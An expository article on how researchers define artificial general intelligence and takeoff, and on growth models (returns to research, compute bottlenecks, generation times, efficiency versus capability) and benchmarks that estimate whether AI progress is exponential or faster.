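# Measuring how close AI is to general intelligence and takeoff, and whether its progress is exponential or faster

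## What AGI, takeoff and super-exponential growth mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. The policy researcher Helen Toner traces the term to the early 2000s, when "general" distinguished the idea from the programs of the time, which each did a single job such as filtering spam. Takeoff is a period when AI capability or its effects grow much faster than before, usually because AI systems do much of AI research. Some researchers expect a takeoff and others doubt it will happen. Laboratories, research institutes and economists publish many figures that are relevant to how near AGI and takeoff are, from test scores and task lengths to revenue. Much of the argument over these figures is about the shape of their growth. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially. If the percentage keeps rising,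 the growth is super-exponential, and a forecast that assumes a constant percentage will put every milestone too late.

### Rival definitions of AGI

Some definitions of AGI are based on a list of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. They are measured with tests like those that psychologists give to people. Each ability counts for 10% of an AGI score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-5, which OpenAI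 released in August 2025, scored 57%, with no points for storing long-term memories.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. The choice of faculties is also open to dispute. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also uses ten, but gives attention and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, their own entries.

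OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Judging whether a system meets that definition requires evidence that no such battery can provide, about which paid tasks employers hand over to AI, or could hand over at a lower cost. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a separate concept, which they call Replacement AI and which includes physical work. Even when the wording of a definition is fixed, people can disagree about whether a system meets it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, used her newsletter Planned Obsolescence to dispute the writer Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition.

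Cotra prefers a milestone inside the AI industry. She would say that AI had fully automated AI research and development if the leading AI company dismissed its entire technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks slowed by less than 25%. She admits in Planned Obsolescence that the 25% is arbitrary, and defines three other milestones on the same scale. At "adequacy", AI systems can make some progress without people, however slowly. At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the people. At "supremacy", progress would speed up if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse.

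Cotra's comparison with farming shows why high productivity should not be mistaken for adequacy. Yields would collapse without tractors, but farm machinery still falls short of adequacy because yields would fall to zero without farmers. Similarly, a company may truthfully report that AI has multiplied its engineers' output even though its AI systems could not carry on alone for a month. No company will dismiss its staff to test this, so the evidence has to come from company records and from trials that compare work with and without AI. According to Mogensen and Stockton in *Beyond benchmarks*, Cotra would like to see records of the share of code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed.

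Toner points out that AI abilities are "jagged", far above human level in some areas and far below it in others, so a system could meet some of these definitions years before it meets others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used five families of definitions to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, psychological test batteries or the efficiency of learning new skills did not support it, and the economic ones could not be applied without data on AI replacing labour. A single author did all the scoring, from sources of 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. They do show that the definitions refer to different quantities, and that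 more data on one will not settle an argument about another.

### Takeoff in capability and takeoff in effect

A timeline is a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. Takeoff speed concerns what happens after that, according to CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff*. In the classic version, a takeoff runs from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans in nearly every field. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs of decades or centuries, moderate ones of months or years, and fast ones of minutes to days. The start and end of a takeoff are hard to define, and the research group AI Impacts says the criteria for whether one has occurred are generally ambiguous.

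Tom Davidson defined the start and end of takeoff more precisely in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. His takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends when it could automate 100%. Both thresholds measure capability rather than use. Firms may leave a capable system unused for years because of regulation, caution or the difficulty of reorganising work around it.

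Cotra looks instead at physical technology. In Planned Obsolescence, she supposes that AI takes over the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and considers how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, software improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, with little visible outside the companies, and centuries' worth of inventions follow almost at once. On the slow view, the self-improvement loop has to include chip factories, robots and power plants, and the change takes some years. She suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, because they think AI scientists would only speed research up modestly or keep it from stagnating. This would explain how two people can agree that AGI is five years away but disagree completely about how much that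 matters.

Other definitions use economic output, such as how quickly the world economy doubles. But total output can grow slowly while the part of the economy that matters grows fast. If a sector makes up 1% of an otherwise static economy and doubles every year, it adds 1% to total output in its first year and about 24% in its sixth, though its own growth rate never changes. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that gradual technical progress in AI could likewise show up in GDP as a sudden jump. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, goes further and argues that AI could take over before GDP accelerates at all. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* instead follows direct economic effects because it considers earlier signals more speculative. Both positions are reasonable for their purposes, since economic data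 could help confirm a takeoff but are poorly suited to giving early warning of one.

### Recursive self-improvement

The usual reason for expecting a takeoff is recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term in *When AI builds itself* (2026) for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. It says this has not happened and is not inevitable. Other people mean much less by the term. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the idea into parts.

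The weakest condition is a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers find better training methods, and those methods produce a more capable AI that helps with the next round. Most technologies have loops of some kind, as when computers help engineers design computers. A stronger condition is that AI could make technical improvements on its own, at least as good as those of human researchers and at the same cost. "Self-sustaining acceleration" is stronger in a different way, because it requires progress to keep speeding up without anyone adding staff or chips. "Intelligence explosion", in this usage, is the mathematical extreme in which capability goes to infinity in a finite time.

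The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that this does not follow, because good ideas may get harder to find. Progress speeds up only if the extra help from each better AI outweighs the extra difficulty of the next improvement. If the difficulty grows faster, self-improvement still adds to progress, but growth gradually fades. A company could thus automate all of its research and see no lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also allow that self-improvement might make AI rapidly better at the optimisation problems of AI research but not at the wider range of economically useful tasks.

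### The shapes of growth

The table follows five invented quantities that all start at 1.

| Type of growth | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | On a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds 1 every year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Curve that flattens |
| Exponential: doubles every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | Straight line |
| Exponential with a step up: doubles every year, then quadruples every year after year 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 | Two straight lines with a kink |
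| Super-exponential: multiplies by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 | Curve that bends upward |
| Hyperbolic: 6 divided by the years left until year 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | no finite value | Curve that bends upward and turns vertical at year 6 |

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Steady percentage growth therefore appears as a straight line, and researchers look for bends because they show that the percentage growth rate has changed.

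Hyperbolic growth is a kind of super-exponential growth. In the table, its first doubling takes three years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into six years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula has to fail before the date when it reaches infinity. It can still describe the years before it fails. The hyperbolic quantity starts slowly and does not catch up with the linear one until year 5.

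In the step-up row, the quantity doubles every year until year 4, when it quadruples. If the new rate holds, the quantity reaches 512 in year 6. If the yearly multiplier instead keeps doubling, to 8 and then to 16, it reaches 4,096. The data up to year 4 are identical in both cases, but the causes differ. A new training method or a burst of investment can raise the growth rate once. For the rate to keep rising, whatever drives it has to strengthen as AI improves, and recursive self-improvement is the main candidate.

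It can be hard to tell a single increase in the pace of progress from a continuing acceleration. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and this fits a single increase in pace. But Epoch AI's method looked for only one breakpoint, and its researchers acknowledge on their page about the index that real accelerations might be more continuous. Several separate increases, each with its own cause, could also look like a continuing acceleration.

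Growth may also slow down. The early part of an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential, and Anthropic concedes that its own upward trends could turn out to be S-curves, though it thinks this is unlikely.

### How far, how fast, and whether the speed is rising

People often confuse three questions about AI progress. One good measurement against a human standard can show how far AI has come. Showing how fast it is improving takes at least two measurements. Showing whether that rate is rising takes at least three, and small errors in any of them can reverse the answer. The three answers are independent, so AI could reach AGI soon at a steady exponential rate, or it could be accelerating while still far from AGI.

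Anthropic's report estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months, down from every seven, which would mean that growth is accelerating. It illustrates this with three Claude models. The first could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024, the second roughly 90-minute tasks a year later, and the third 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length grew roughly 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so growth slowed across these three models. Three models from one company are too few to show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, so the case for acceleration has to rest on the longer series.

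### What a good indicator needs

Measuring whether AI progress is exponential or faster first requires a scale without a ceiling, because a percentage score must flatten as it nears 100, even if models keep improving. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Anthropic says models went from scores in the low single digits to saturation in two years on SWE-bench, which tests how well they fix faults in real software.

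An open-ended scale also needs units of equal size, at least for questions about speed. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ideal scale to a thermometer, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat, and argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Suppose true ability rises steadily as 1, 2, 3, 4, but a test returns the squares, 1, 4, 9, 16. The test ranks the models correctly but shows an acceleration that didn't happen. This objection is serious for claims about acceleration and much weaker for claims about which model is better. It is also weaker when the unit is meaningful in itself, such as hours of work or dollars, although each extra hour doesn't necessarily represent the same increase in ability.

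The indicator should be linked to the outcome people care about. OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark of realistic job tasks, with the help of hundreds of experts. Models soon matched professionals on it, but Epoch AI observed that the economic effects of AI remained muted. Benchmark tasks tend to be more clearly defined than the work people do in their jobs.

Scores are hard to compare over time when researchers have to replace each saturated test with a harder one. Companies also usually announce scores when they release a model, which makes comparison harder because the public record may lag behind their best internal results by an unknown and varying interval. According to Mogensen and Stockton, Cotra suggests that companies publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

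Finally, an indicator should be hard to game. Hendrycks and colleagues note that companies sometimes raise their scores by training on material close to the test, and they recommend rewording the questions to see whether performance holds. A measure can also mislead unintentionally. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and AI produces them easily.

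## Growth models: when AI that improves AI would speed up progress

The prediction that AI progress will be faster than exponential comes from mathematical models of the self-improvement loop. Most of these models hold the number of chips fixed and follow only software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that determine how much a company can do with its chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) justifies this focus by how quickly the software loop can run. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, but better hardware takes years because it requires factories and data centres. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that sustains itself without extra chips or staff.

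### The basic equation

The simplest models consist of one equation:

dA/dt = k·A^p

Here A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k sets the pace, and p measures how strongly the current level of AI affects further progress. When p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, and growth is hyperbolic. When p is below 1, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls.

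The table gives doubling times in years when A starts at 1 and k is 0.7 a year.

| Exponent p | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 2.37 | 3.35 | Percentage growth fades |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.30 | Diverges after 2.86 years |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. At p = 1.5 this factor is 0.71, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2.86 years. At p = 1.05 the formula still diverges, but only after 28.6 years, and each doubling takes 97% as long as the last. Over the first few doublings, that would be hard to distinguish from exponential growth in noisy data.

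Before equations of this kind were applied to AI, the economist Michael Kremer used them in 1993 to describe how world population and output sped up over the very long run (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

### Returns to research

To find p, researchers usually start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, progress depends on research effort R and on the technology already achieved:

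dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets how productive research is. λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number rarely doubles what they achieve. β is positive because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so A's percentage growth slows.

The result can change if AI does all the research. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that research labour then rises in proportion to software efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of R turns the exponent into 1 + λ − β. This exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β, or in other words whenever the ratio λ/β is above 1. That ratio is the returns to research,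 r. Leaving duplicated work aside, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, so his figures are not comparable with these.)

Suppose that r is 1.2 and λ is 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times as much research as the previous one. But twice as many AI researchers are now working, so the doubling takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last. At r = 1 the factor is 1 and growth is exponential. At r = 0.8 it is 1.19, so progress slows even though AI does all the research. Progress accelerates only slightly when r is just above 1. At r = 1.2, if the first doubling took a year, the first five would take about four years instead of five.

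In this model, A measures the number of AI researchers the chips can run, not their intelligence. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent.

Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated it at 0.83 (standard error 0.15) for computer chess, the field with the best data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises their work and concludes that hyperbolic growth in software remains plausible but unproven. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson) and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill) give other estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026)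 collects these figures and adds a new one. The last column of the table assumes that λ is 1.

| Source | Field | Central r | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
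| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 | 1.00 to 0.59 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, but they know neither rate well. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth at the frontier that range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort triples every year, that range alone puts r between 0.8 and 2.1. Estimates of research effort also depend on what is counted. Staff numbers at OpenAI have grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to Tadepalli, but including the computing power used in experiments raises the growth of research effort to about 3.2-fold, which lowers r by roughly a quarter.

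The estimates also come from years when people did the research and the supply of chips was growing fast. Applying them to AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips is an extrapolation, and using the chess and vision figures means extrapolating from a different technology as well. Ho and Whitfill think the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise.

### The need for computing power

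AI research requires thinking and experiments, and experiments need chips. If more of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions. Between zero and 1, extra thinking with the same chips raises research output only up to a ceiling, and above 1 there is no ceiling.

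Tom Davidson works through the objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. With a standard formula and an elasticity of about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. If thinking and computing power have equal weight in the formula, lowering the elasticity from 0.83 to 0.5 reduces this ceiling from 32 to 2. Epoch AI, which has put forward a version of the objection, concedes that it knows of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research. A ceiling of 30 would not rule out a takeoff in any ordinary sense, because it would still allow 30 years of software progress, at the old pace, in one year.

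Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of staff and computing power. They got 2.58 when they counted all research computing, which implies no ceiling. Counting experiments at the scale of the largest models gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that extra thinking is nearly useless without extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

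One reply to the objection is that software progress also lets researchers run more experiments with the same compute. Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run, the two inputs grow at the same rate. Acceleration then requires only that r be above 1, whatever the elasticity. AI researchers might also learn more from each experiment by designing it more carefully.

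This reply fails if the important experiments must be as large as the biggest training runs, because a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of those. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and validate. Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli's summary, the researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale.

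Cunningham and colleagues see two possible explanations for such findings. Algorithmic progress may inherently require scale, in which case it would stall soon after the supply of chips stopped growing. Or researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their employers were building ever larger ones, and would find other methods if chips became scarce. Historical data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because computing power grew throughout the period. The bottleneck is a serious reason to doubt that a software explosion would last long, but the evidence does not show that it would prevent one.

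### Acceleration without divergence

Ord questions whether faster-than-exponential growth must be hyperbolic. In the basic equation it must be, but only because that equation makes progress depend on a power of A. He replaces the power with an arbitrary function, dA/dt = f(A). Growth is then faster than exponential if f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate, rises without limit as A rises. To reach infinity at a finite date, A has to pass through every level, however high, in a finite total time. The time spent at each level is proportional to 1/f(A), so the integral of 1/f(A) has to be finite.

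The function f(A) = A·log(A) meets the condition for super-exponential growth but not the one for divergence. A's percentage growth rate keeps rising, and A grows as the exponential of an exponential, but it stays finite at every date. Ord thinks a company might see this pattern if each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers. In the continuous equation, such cases occupy only a narrow zone between exponential and hyperbolic growth.

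Growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite is the normal case once the model allows for the time each round takes. A company has to develop an improvement and put it into use before the improved AI can work on the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. With p = 2, k = 1 a year and a starting value of A = 1, A diverges after exactly one year in the continuous equation. If the improvements instead arrive once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A can't diverge with any fixed generation time, however large the gain from each round.

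For progress to diverge in a finite time, each round of improvement must take less time than the last, with the times shrinking towards zero fast enough. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers and then do the next round of work in half the time. If the first round takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many rounds fit into four years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would not shrink fast enough, because their sum grows without limit. When the times shrink fast enough, the gain per round can be small, or even diminishing, as long as the gains add up without limit.

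Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. In the path he thinks plausible, AI at first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. Once generation times reach a floor, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, and it eventually flattens as AI nears some limit. Measurements taken while the growth rate is rising would correctly show super-exponential growth, but it would be wrong to extrapolate that growth to infinity.

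Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of hyperbolic growth. If a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a hyperbola might fit the data well. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never diverge. Whether growth diverges depends on how f behaves at levels nobody has reached, so Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out divergence without strong assumptions.

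Rising growth rates do not show that AI is causing the increase, since investment can raise them too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one that determines whether an epidemic spreads. When it is above 1, later development cycles amplify each improvement instead of damping it. In this model, AI research can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without crossing it.

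Ord's analysis is also relevant to the choice of measure. Changing the scale can create or hide super-exponential growth, but taking logarithms cannot hide divergence, because the logarithm of a quantity that becomes infinite also becomes infinite. However, some measures can diverge without anything extraordinary happening. The time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, would be infinite for a system that never made a mistake on the kinds of task in the test. Such a system might still be unable to learn on the job or think creatively.

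### Efficiency and capability

In the Jones model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks and lets AI improve in capability, which is the share of those tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is the amount of work it gets out of a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can do. Better work on a task that AI already does counts as efficiency.

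AI must improve in both efficiency and capability to sustain a software intelligence explosion. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little computing power for the tasks it can do, but people still have to do the rest, which limits the pace of research, while if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own return to research, and an explosion requires both returns to be above 1. The lower return determines the pace of progress in the long run.

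Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four widely differing estimates. The one based on the prices of open models is 3.2-fold a year and gets half the weight. The estimate based on the computing power needed to train language models is 2.7-fold, and the one from image recognition is 2.5-fold. Counting only improvements that work at any scale gives 1.1-fold. Using the price data alone would raise the return to 1.36, and using the scale-independent figure alone would lower it to 0.1.

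Nobody has a list of which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. Those horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. Tadepalli also estimates how research work is spread across short and long tasks. Under that estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still required humans. The resulting capability return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

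The estimate of how work is spread rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. When Tadepalli fits the same curve to tasks longer than one hour, its main parameter falls from 1.31 to 0.52. The two values would be about the same if the data had the assumed shape. The capability return would still be about 1.4 with the lower value, so this weakness alone does not overturn the result. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with automatic scoring and little outside context, so success on them may overstate how much of a laboratory's work AI can take over.

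Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges to allow for uncertainty in all of them. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, only the capability return was in 37%, only the efficiency return was in 7%, and neither was in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws is more robust. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

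The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. Even a return well above 1 would therefore not rule out a compute bottleneck. The model also assumes that AI never automates research completely, and it counts superhuman judgement about what to study only as a gain in efficiency, which makes an explosion look harder than it may be.

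### Whether the loop sustained itself in 2026

Tadepalli calculates where recent rates of progress would lead if they continued indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI was already improving AI research enough in 2026 for acceleration to sustain itself, while people still did much of the work. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and how strongly AI capability responds to more efficient algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself when the product is above 1.

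They set the returns to research at 1, assuming that efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. With returns of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles for progress to keep its pace. They use Epoch AI's data to estimate how capability relates to computing power, which implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency is worth about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A gain of 4.5 points therefore has to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. One point is the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

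To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that Claude multiplies their output by about four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The true figure is probably even lower, because the survey answers are likely too high and staff time is only one input to research.

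That conclusion is sensitive to both the gain per point and the threshold. An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, it would just have reached 15% per point. The threshold could also be too high. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, and research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7% and the loop meets it. But in July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the returns and raise the threshold. In a note on the paper published by METR (2026), two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid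 acceleration.

Even a loop that passed the test might not keep passing it for long. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Once AI has cut that step's computing power to almost nothing, the total has nearly halved and can fall little further until AI learns to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind. They also describe a slower loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips. That loop could sustain an acceleration even if software alone could not, but they left it out of the calculation.

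### What researchers would have to measure

The models need different data, and a company could publish much of it without revealing its methods.

| Model | Condition for continuing acceleration | Quantities to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | r above 1 when AI does all the research | Growth of software efficiency; growth of research effort |
| Computing-power bottleneck | AI labour can replace experiments, or experiments get cheaper as fast as AI labour does | Progress with more staff, more chips or both; the smallest useful size of experiment |
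| Ord | Growth rate rises without limit; for divergence, generation time also shrinks towards zero fast enough | Generation times for each kind of training, and how far they can fall |
| *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* | Reproduction number above 1 | Strength of feedback; how well improvements carry over to successors; length of development cycles; rising difficulty |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency and capability returns both above 1 | Cost of running AI at fixed performance; time horizons; lengths of research tasks; growth of research staff |
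| Cunningham and colleagues | Product of the three responses above 1 | Share of research spending on staff, experiments and running AI; research gain per unit of capability |

In Tadepalli's model, knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

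Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to test how replaceable computing power is by giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both. They found no public data on what companies spend on running AI for their own research. They find the research gain from slightly better AI hardest to estimate, and trials that compare work with and without AI do not measure it directly. A suitable trial would give some researchers a newer model and others an older one, then compare how much research each group completed.

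## Tests of general ability and of paid work

A test of how near AI is to general intelligence needs a list of tasks, a group of people to set the standard, and a rule for combining the results. Researchers have made these choices very differently, which explains much of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived.

### Levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid called Levels of AGI. The rows grade performance. An "Emerging" system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better, a "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" one reaches at least the 90th. The levels above Expert are "Exceptional" and "Superhuman". The two columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task, from general systems, which handle a wide range of mental work, including learning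 new skills.

A system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so a few excellent results do not raise it. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. The chatbots were Competent at writing short essays and simple code but still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. No system had reached Competent AGI, the level that best fits many earlier definitions of AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter fits Exceptional, two levels higher.

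Those ratings are now out of date, and the grid came without a test for updating them. Morris and colleagues acknowledged that clear ratings would require a standard set of tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected that the grid allows only two categories, narrow and general, and proposed five levels of generality instead.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues provide tasks for measuring their AGI score and split the ten points for each ability among narrower skills. For reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know) two each, and planning and adaptation one each. GPT-5 earned seven of the ten. It lost two on induction and one on adaptation, which tests whether a system can infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses. The table gives the points for all ten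 abilities.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
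| Total | 27 | 57 | 30 |

Images and sound account for 12 of the 30 points gained. Ten came from vision and hearing, and two from working memory for pictures and for mixed media. A model can add each kind of input only once, so these gains are a poor guide to how fast the score will rise in future.

The definition consists of task descriptions with examples, which anyone can use to grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date, but two graders may give the same model different scores. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also relied on the original scores.

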